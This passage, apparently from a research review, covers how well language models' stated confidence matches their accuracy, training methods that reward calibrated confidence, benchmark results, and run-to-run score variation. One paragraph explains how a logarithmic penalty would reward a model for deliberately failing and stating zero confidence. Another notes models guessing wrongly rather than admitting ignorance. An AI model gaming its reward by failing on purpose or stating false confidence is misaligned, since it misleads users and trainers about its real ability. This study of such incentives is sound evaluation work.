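| Llama 3 model (parameters) | FActScore AUROC | FActScore ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.696 | 0.278 | 0.942 | 0.246 |
| 3 billion | 0.692 | 0.215 | 0.947 | 0.049 |
| 8 billion | 0.789 | 0.215 | 0.806 | 0.052 |
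| 70 billion | 0.913 | 0.141 | 0.890 | 0.086 |
| 405 billion | 0.920 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.231 |

Both measures improve with model size on biographies, but the largest of the five models has the worst AUROC on SimpleQA. The smallest models answer very few SimpleQA questions correctly, so their high scores are based on only a few correct answers and may be partly due to luck. That doesn't explain why AUROC drops between the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Two of the stronger models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had slightly better AUROC on SimpleQA with plain agreement than with C3.

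C3 has the same limit that Yax and colleagues found. A wrong answer that stays the same through every distraction scores as high as a right one, and Wu and colleagues found a cluster of such questions in high-school statistics. The method can expose a wrong answer that changes under distraction, but it requires 60 answers per question.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

All of these methods take the model as it is. Developers can also train it to state better numbers. In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model tries each training problem many times and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing just as right-or-wrong benchmarks do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that this harms calibration. Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards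 (RLCR), has the model state its confidence and subtracts a Brier penalty:

R = y − (c − y)²

The symbols c and y mean the same as in the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward works out as

p² − (c − p)²

The model's expected reward rises with its accuracy and, at any given accuracy, is highest when the model states its true chance of being correct. If that chance is 60%, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 60% and 0.27 when it states 90%.

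The choice of penalty matters, even among strictly proper ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on its penalties. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem and states 50% confidence. Its expected reward is 0.5 for correctness minus a logarithmic penalty of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), or −0.19. If it instead writes an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 0, so the penalty would teach it to fail on purpose. With the Brier penalty, the expected reward for the honest attempt is 0.25, which is better than the 0 it would still get for failing deliberately.

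Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with the same reward. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Wang and colleagues explain why the method often achieves less. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the numbers it writes, and reasoning models start out writing a few high ones. Training pushes the model toward any other number in proportion to how often it already writes that number. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If it states 95% confidence in half its runs and 30% in the other half, training quickly shifts it toward 30%. If it states 30% in only one run out of a hundred, the push toward that figure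 is about 25 times weaker.

This happened to the RLCR-trained Qwen3-8B from the previous section, whose AUROC stayed flat during training. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the final comparison, however, AUROC averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks was higher after RLCR (82.4%) than in the original model (71.9%).

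The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They ran each training question 50 times and gave every response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 40 of the 50 responses were right, the target is 90% for a right response and 40% for a wrong one, and the average target across all 50 is still 80%. They balanced the examples so that every level of confidence appeared equally often. The model learned to state its confidence from all the responses but learned reasoning only from the correct ones.

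| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Other subjects ECE | Other subjects AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 71.9% | 46.9% | 65.7% |
| Reward for right answers only | 31.5% | 73.2% | 51.5% | 64.2% |
| RLCR | 14.5% | 82.4% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6% | 86.3% | 18.2% | 71.3% |

CalibSFT also improved the averages of the four other calibration-training methods the researchers tried. All the training questions were mathematical, and the results were weaker outside mathematics, as the metacognition study would suggest. On non-mathematical questions, even the best version's confidence was off by 18 points on average, and it ranked its answers only slightly better than the untrained model did.

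### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before or after it answers a question. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence stated before answering should be trained to match the model's success rate over many runs (capability calibration), and confidence stated afterwards to predict whether the answer just written is correct (response calibration).

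CALIBER has the model state both confidence figures and trains each on its own target. Finlay and colleagues compared it with simpler schemes on mathematics problems, using models of 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. CALIBER's scores cover only the figure stated after reasoning.

| When the model states confidence | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reasoning only (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
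| Before reasoning only (CoCA-lite) | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Before and after (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before answering had an excellent ECE but an AUROC barely above chance, because it gave nearly the same number every time. Confidence stated before answering also can't distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

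At 30 billion parameters, CALIBER did about as well as RLCR on mathematics. It did better on unfamiliar material, with a lower ECE at both model sizes on all three question sets from outside mathematics. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE on those three sets rose at both sizes, which supports their argument about matching targets to timing. Calibration remained poor on SimpleQA, the hardest set, where the models got about 5% of questions right and CALIBER's ECE was 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger.

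The 7-billion-parameter model had most of its final confidence before it started to reason. On the non-mathematics datasets, reasoning raised its stated confidence by an average of only 5 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong.

Developers can also train a model to signal doubt partway through its reasoning. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, so that software could look up the missing fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and nothing with it. With these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%.

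After training, accuracy across six sets of factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of that gain must come from formatting, since the untrained model ended only 59% of its responses with a proper answer line, while the trained model did so nearly every time. The share of wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 38% to 59%.

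## How well models' confidence matches their accuracy on factual and reasoning questions

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that stated confidence was almost no help in predicting which answers were right. Other measurements published in 2026 disagree with that result and with one another. Some models come within a few percentage points of perfect calibration, while others state confidence 50 points higher than their accuracy. The results vary partly because the models differ, but much of the variation comes from the tests.

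### Accuracy and calibration on the same questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question three times. The questions are divided equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, requests for a particular word in a well-known book, and facts that are practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. One person also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

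Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but it had the same Brier score as Claude Opus 4.6, which got fewer questions right. Because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, the two models' confidence was not equally useful despite the tie. The last column of the table shows the Brier score each test-taker would have had if it had given its own average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which is A(1 − A) for accuracy A.

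| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence never varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6's confidence improved its score by 0.079, about twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's did. The one human volunteer's confidence produced the largest improvement, 0.103, but a single person's result can't be generalized to people as a whole.

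Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence every time. Even a well-calibrated model can score worse than this guesser, who does well by usually being wrong and always stating low confidence. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that is right two-thirds of the time and always states 67% would score about 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the five even though its confidence was informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was too, but it would have scored far better by stating the same confidence every time.

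Newer models were often better calibrated, as Rabanser and colleagues also found for agents. The Brier score of Anthropic's Opus models improved from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6. But Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the study, had the worst score of all 15 models.

On the unknowable questions, the better models were underconfident. They usually stated 25% confidence but picked the right option much more often than that. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it described 25 as guessing randomly among four options.

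### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports that eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on some tests and underconfident on others. The table compares four of them on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, and on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test.

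| | LSAT logic: accuracy | LSAT logic: confidence | SAT reading: accuracy | SAT reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.0% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.9% | 80.9% | 97.7% | 84.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | 97.7% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles it usually got wrong than on the reading questions it usually got right. Both tests were easy for o3, which was underconfident on both.

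Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. In the extreme case, a model that always states 80% confidence is overconfident by 20 points on a test where it is right 60% of the time and underconfident by 15 points on one where it is right 95% of the time. Testers will therefore tend to find overconfidence on a challenging benchmark and may find underconfidence in the same model on an old, easy one.

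The LSAT and the SAT differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty alone. A model might be told that an American man lived to at least 25, then asked to guess his age at death and state the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the true chance for any guess. The models' confidence rose less than the true chance as the range widened. On average, they were overconfident at the 1-year range, where they stated 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%, and underconfident at the 20-year range, where they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

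On LifeEval, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models but hardly more accurate. Their guesses had a 54.2% average chance of being right, compared with 52.8% for chat models. But their average ECE was 0.037 compared with 0.150, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48. Memory may explain some of the difference in calibration. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the answers and found strong signs that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had recalled the life tables in about 71% of their answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one answer, and its ECE was still 0.040.

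Difficulty is also unusually easy to judge in LifeEval, because a 1-year range is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one, while a question about an obscure date offers no such clue. This may be why stated confidence appears much more informative on LifeEval than in Wu and colleagues' tests, which covered models from the same years.

Reasoning models could still be badly overconfident on other material. In HaluEval, the models judged whether each of 2,000 prepared answers was correct, and half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 95.7%, while the other four reasoning models averaged between 53% and 62%, close to the 50% of answers that were correct. The prompt presented every answer as one the model had given earlier, so Sonnet 4 may have favored the answers because it treated them as its own.

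Many models tested on demanding formal logic were also poorly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs made of equations and state their confidence. They concluded that accepting answers above a confidence cutoff would be unreliable.

### Newer models on document work

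*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on a task that resembles a junior analyst's job. The models answered each of 41 questions three times, using a folder of invented financial documents. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held irrelevant files.

With the clean folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. With the cluttered folder, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 answers. Its confidence in those averaged 98.4%, and 81.4% of them were right. Its stated confidence was therefore nearly constant and about 16 points too high.

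Sánchez calls Claude Fable 5 close to calibrated with the clean folder, but is referring only to its answers at 90% confidence or more, which averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. Only 65% of its 20 answers at 80% to 89% confidence were right. Across all the published confidence groups, Fable 5's expected calibration error works out to about 0.05 with the clean folder and 0.10 with the cluttered one, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures probably exaggerate the models' overconfidence somewhat, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong.

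The same contrast between the two companies' models appeared in a much larger test. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, had 19 language models label texts, for example by the emotion they express or whether they contain misinformation. They added one line to the prompt to get a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The table gives each model's median over 15 labeling tasks.

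| | ECE | Share of texts labeled with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 19% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

The three best-calibrated models rarely reported high confidence, which was appropriate on these tasks because even trained people disagree about many of the labels. GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in its labels for three-quarters of the texts, and a quarter of those labels were wrong.

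The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the OpenAI and Google models ran at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers. ConfidenceBench suggests that this setting matters. GPT-5's Brier score there improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort. At high effort it was 0.121, but the difference between standard and high was smaller than the variation between runs, so more reasoning seems to help only up to a point.

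A model with a low median ECE can still be badly calibrated on a particular task. Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, had a median ECE of 0.157, better than 16 of the 19 language models. But when judging empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the texts and labeled only 38% of them correctly.

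A low ECE can be misleading. A decision model with only 0.6 billion parameters had a median ECE of 0.128, lower than Jev's, but its confidence was almost useless for choosing which labels to trust.

### Overconfident forecasts that still rank problems usefully

Conversely, a model's confidence can be far too high but still rank problems in a useful order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks.

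The researchers excluded eight conjectures that already had solutions and five with faulty statements. The model proved or disproved nine of the remaining 87, and the software Lean checked the proofs.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
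| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The average stated chance was 0.617, which implies about 54 successes out of 87. There were 9, a rate of 0.103. Because the model was overconfident in every band, ECE is the difference between the average stated chance and the actual rate, about 0.51. The Brier score was 0.351. Stating 50% for every conjecture would have scored 0.25, and stating 10.3% would have scored 0.093.

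The order of the forecasts was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. A simple correction separates the order from the exaggeration. Suppose someone subtracts 51.4 percentage points, the average overstatement, from every forecast. The order doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.714. But the Brier score falls by the square of 0.514, or 0.264, from 0.351 to about 0.087. Three-quarters of the original score came from exaggerating every forecast by the same amount. (The correction uses the outcomes it is supposed to predict, so it would probably work less well on new problems.)

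Ranking the conjectures by the model's forecasts could have saved a mathematician effort. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance (23.5%), and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician who picked 17 conjectures at random would have expected fewer than two successes. But the forecasts for the top 17 were much too high, since they implied at least 12 successes.

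With only nine successes, though, forecasts that contained no information would have an average AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.10, so 0.714 is only about two standard errors above chance. The successes also weren't fully independent, since one method settled two related conjectures and another settled three.

Khaitan and colleagues attribute the overconfidence partly to the model's habit of treating a promising reduction as a proof. For example, the model gave one conjecture a 90% chance, reduced it to a set of inequalities, and couldn't prove them. The study's design probably contributed too, because a model that picks problems it expects to solve will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated. Its forecasts might be less inflated on problems someone else had chosen. The study also has no forecasts below 50%.

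### Guessing when the answer is not known

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, proposes a score that penalizes wrong answers, to counter the incentive to guess. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

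hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Correct answers, including lucky guesses, don't enter the formula, so the rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are false.

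A lower rate therefore doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Its rate is 80% (8 of the 10 questions it didn't answer correctly). Another answers 20 correctly, gets 16 wrong and declines 64. Its rate is only 20% (16 of 80), although it gave twice as many wrong answers.

In October 2026, the hallucination rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort, and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. The slightly older Fable 5.1 also combined high accuracy with a high hallucination rate. It answered 68% of questions correctly,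 and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46. That implies it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly, which is roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right and gives its hallucination rate.

At the other extreme, Artificial Analysis reported in September that MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%. A model can reach a very low rate while knowing very little if it declines to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

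The net score combines the two, and the best models have improved on it. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed the questions that had become too easy.

### Confidence in words

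People often express confidence in words such as "likely", and models that explain forecasts to the public have to do the same. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood next year, and had them choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". This tests whether a model can put given probabilities into words, which is a different skill from judging its own answers.

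Six of the nine models were consistent, scoring above 0.8 out of 1 for consistency over ten runs of the same case. But the phrases often didn't match the numbers. The researchers' "calibration score" is high when a model uses stronger phrases for larger probabilities, and lower when it leaves some phrases unused. The score therefore measures the order and range of a model's phrases, and doesn't compare its confidence with how often events occur. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.96, followed by Qwen3-32B at 0.78.

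GPT-5.4's phrases also fit the probability ranges that experts assign to them, with an average error of about 8 percentage points. Most of the other models had average errors of 24 to 41 points and tended to make events sound more likely than they were.

The models also had to describe how certain the estimate was, which depends on how closely the 100 numbers cluster. GPT-5.4 was again perfectly consistent, but its calibration score fell to 0.37, and no model did better than 0.40. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were. Supplying the summary statistics directly didn't help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words. But the low scores are partly due to how the researchers measured certainty. When they used the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Six of the nine models also had eight billion parameters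 or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about most large models.

### What holds across the tests and what depends on them

Models' confidence falls too little as questions get harder. This explains their overconfidence on logic puzzles and underconfidence on easy reading questions, and it fits their inflated forecasts for open conjectures. Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration, since some of the models that answer the most questions correctly are also the most likely to guess when they lack the answer.

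Some differences between models also seem to persist across tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident about financial documents and text labels, and its Ultra version was overconfident about mathematics. Three separate groups ran these tests on very different tasks, so one unusual question set is unlikely to explain the pattern. The evidence that Claude models are better calibrated is weaker, because it comes from fewer tests and includes clear exceptions such as Sonnet 4 on HaluEval.

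The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and sometimes its direction, depends on the test, as does the ranking of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, but in the labeling study Gemini 3.1 Pro's median ECE was more than three times that of the best model. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and the labeling study limited the model's reasoning effort, so there is no way to tell how much each difference contributed.

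It is also unknown how the wording of the confidence request affects the confidence models report. ConfidenceBench told models what 25%, 50% and 100% mean, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option on the multiple-choice tests, and Ibrahim and Zaki added a single line. Ibrahim and Zaki found that their line barely changed accuracy (the median change was 0.2 points), but that doesn't show how a different wording would have affected reported confidence. None of these studies compared several wordings on the same model and questions.

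Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that anyone who wants to rely on a model's stated confidence check it on a small set of examples with known answers for each kind of judgment. Jev's confident labels were right 97.5% of the time when it identified figures of speech but 38% of the time when it judged empathy, so a confidence cutoff that worked well for the first task would have let through mostly wrong answers on the second.

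## Asking the same question again, or in other words

A model's answer, like its stated confidence, can depend on the question's wording. It can also change when the wording stays the same. Some causes of these differences vary from run to run, so a tester can find them by repeating the question. Others stay fixed unless the software or wording changes, so repeating the question won't reveal them.

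### Random draws and rounding

Sampling, the random draw of each token, is the most familiar reason a model answers the same question differently. It has almost no effect when the model strongly favors one answer, but a large one when two answers are equally likely. Over a whole benchmark, many of the lucky and unlucky draws cancel out. The science test GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions. A model with a 50% chance of answering each one correctly would score within about 3.6 percentage points of 50% roughly two-thirds of the time.

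At temperature zero, answers can still change because computers round, which makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does a vast number of additions for every token, and their order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling in the same batch. Thinking Machines traced most of the variation at temperature zero to this effect. Rabanser and colleagues also list the unpredictable order in which chips schedule their parallel work as a cause.

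These rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the software picks.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how far scores can move at temperature zero. They gave open models one question at a time, so that batches couldn't interfere, and repeated each test with 12 random seeds. A seed fixes the random draws, so it shouldn't matter at temperature zero. Most scores on GPQA Diamond didn't move. But when a program called vLLM ran Qwen3 Thinking 30B, the scores averaged 69.3%, with a spread of plus or minus 2.6 points.

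### Inference software and providers

vLLM is an example of inference software, the program that loads a model and computes its answers. Pape and colleagues compared five such programs with a sixth, transformers, which they used as the reference. They kept the model, the prompts and the hardware the same. The table shows the percentage of questions two small models got right.

| | transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama | SGLang | vLLM |
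|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GSM8K | 78.5 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 61.9 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GPQA | 33.3 | 31.8 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 31.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 4B on GPQA | 35.9 | 38.9 | 35.4 | 37.9 | 34.8 | 34.8 |

On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the DeepSeek model's score differed by 16.6 points between the best program and the worst. With Ollama, the model's answer differed from the reference answer on 27% of the questions. On GPQA, which model came first could depend on the program. Qwen3 4B led by five questions with transformers and trailed by one with LMDeploy. Such reversals are unlikely between models of very different ability, and the order stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons.

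The DeepSeek model's scores in the table were identical for all 12 seeds, so someone who used only Ollama could repeat the test many times and never suspect a problem.

Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings, which a tester can correct. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's responses were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with the reference program. A setting seems a more likely cause of this than rounding. How often the model complied with prompts designed to defeat its safety training also varied by up to 8.9 points depending on the program.

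*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on six benchmarks, using five programs. It also found that changing the program could significantly alter scores at temperature zero. The differences were larger on factual tests than on tests of social bias, so the choice of program may matter more for capability questions than for some alignment questions. Both groups want researchers to name the software they used. Pape and colleagues surveyed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that few named it.

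People who use an open model through a hosting company usually don't choose the software. *The Silent Hyperparameter* doesn't cover this case, because its tests ran on the researchers' own machine. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares companies that host the same models. Most were about equally good, but a deployment could match its rivals on one benchmark and fall far below them on another. When the researchers repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days later, prices had mostly stayed the same, but the cheapest acceptable provider had sometimes changed, because companies had dropped out, become unavailable or changed in quality. A routing service that picks the cheapest or least busy provider for each request could therefore give a user different answers on different days, even if the model hasn't changed.

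### Format, option order and paraphrase

Small changes in a prompt's form, syntax or order of answer options can systematically shift a model's answers, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of work applying psychological testing methods to models.

Option order matters most when a model is uncertain. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks option A for the rest. If the right answers to the other 40 are spread evenly over the four letters, it scores 70%. If they are all at A, it scores 100%, and if none are, it scores 60%. A tester can detect this bias by shuffling the options and asking again. A model that can answer the question will choose the same answer under its new letter.

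Alignment questions may have no right answer. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) gave personality questionnaires to ChatGPT and three versions of Llama 2. Reordering the options or using an equivalent prompt significantly changed ChatGPT's scores in 29 of 30 cases. The researchers had no principled way to tell which version of the test showed the model's real personality. Those models are old, and the 2025 review cites later work in which some advanced models gave stable answers to personality questions.

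Formatting changes seem to affect recent agents less. Rabanser and colleagues changed the naming conventions and data formats of their agents' tools, and most models did nearly as well as before.

Paraphrasing can still have a large effect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that surface changes to MMLU questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper presents this as evidence that the models had partly memorized the exam. It also reports that at least 13.8% of MMLU questions had probably leaked into training text. Memorization is a plausible cause, but rewording can also damage a question, as Wu and colleagues suspected theirs had. The risk is especially high in law, where the answer may depend on a single word.

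### Success at least once and success every time

Testers often summarize repeated runs with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. Its stricter counterpart, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed. For a question with success rate μ, it is

pass^k = μ^k

Pass@k is the relevant measure for a mathematician with proof-checking software, because one correct proof is enough and the software can identify it. For an airline whose agent handles refunds, the relevant measure is pass^k, since every customer needs the right decision.

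Testers estimate both measures from n runs, of which c were right. They imagine picking k of the n runs at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k things from n, the estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model answers correctly in nine of ten runs, 126 of the 210 possible sets of four runs contain only right answers. The estimate of pass^4, the chance that four runs are all right, is therefore 126/210, or 0.6. Raising 0.9 to the fourth power gives 0.656, but this method is too high on average. When luck makes the measured success rate too high, the fourth power rises by more than it falls when luck makes the rate too low by the same amount.

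The tester then averages the estimates over all questions. Here is a test with four questions that vary widely in difficulty, each asked ten times.

| | Right answers in ten runs | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.600 |
| Question 3 | 5 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 0.744 | 0.406 |

If a model with an average accuracy of 60% had a 60% chance on every question, its pass@4 (at least one of four attempts correct) would be 0.974 and its pass^4 (all four correct) would be 0.130. For the same average accuracy, pass@k is always lower and pass^k always higher when the model's chance of a correct answer varies between questions, because the failures are concentrated on the same questions. An accuracy of 60% is compatible with a pass^4 anywhere from 0.13 to 0.60, so a tester has to repeat the questions to measure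 it.

### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam applies pass^k to simple questions. Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social-media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. They sorted 500 pilot prompts into 23 basic skills, then wrote new questions for each skill.

According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family of questions in the exam has a seed and three other prompts that change the seed's wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. A new question could be a seed only if at least one of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) answered it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could do it without expertise, and that failure by a leading model would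 look absurd. This process produced 321 seeds, and the finished exam has 136 families covering 20 skills.

The main score is family pass^4. Faisal explains that each model answered every prompt six times, with no web search or code, and that a family passes only if all 16 answers are right (four attempts at each of four prompts). By the formula above, one wrong answer in six runs lowers a prompt's pass^4 from 1 to C(5, 4)/C(6, 4), or one-third.

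The best of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of prompts right on a single try and had a family pass^4 of 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a family pass^4 of 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%. The top five models, which averaged 85.8%, all scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the reliability gap. It ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 points for the weakest model.

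These scores are lower than the single-try scores but much higher than they would be if errors were independent. If Astra had a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would have a 70% chance of getting all 16 right (0.978^16). At the top five models' single-try scores of 96% to 98%, independent errors would give a family pass^4 of 52% to 72%.

The errors must therefore cluster. Astra averages 0.35 errors per family of 16 answers (16 × 0.022 = 0.352), but only 7.6% of families contain any errors. Those families average 4.6 wrong answers each (0.352/0.076). If errors were independent, families with any errors would average only 1.2. Astra is more like model A from the first section than model B, because it gets nearly everything right every time and has a few real weak spots.

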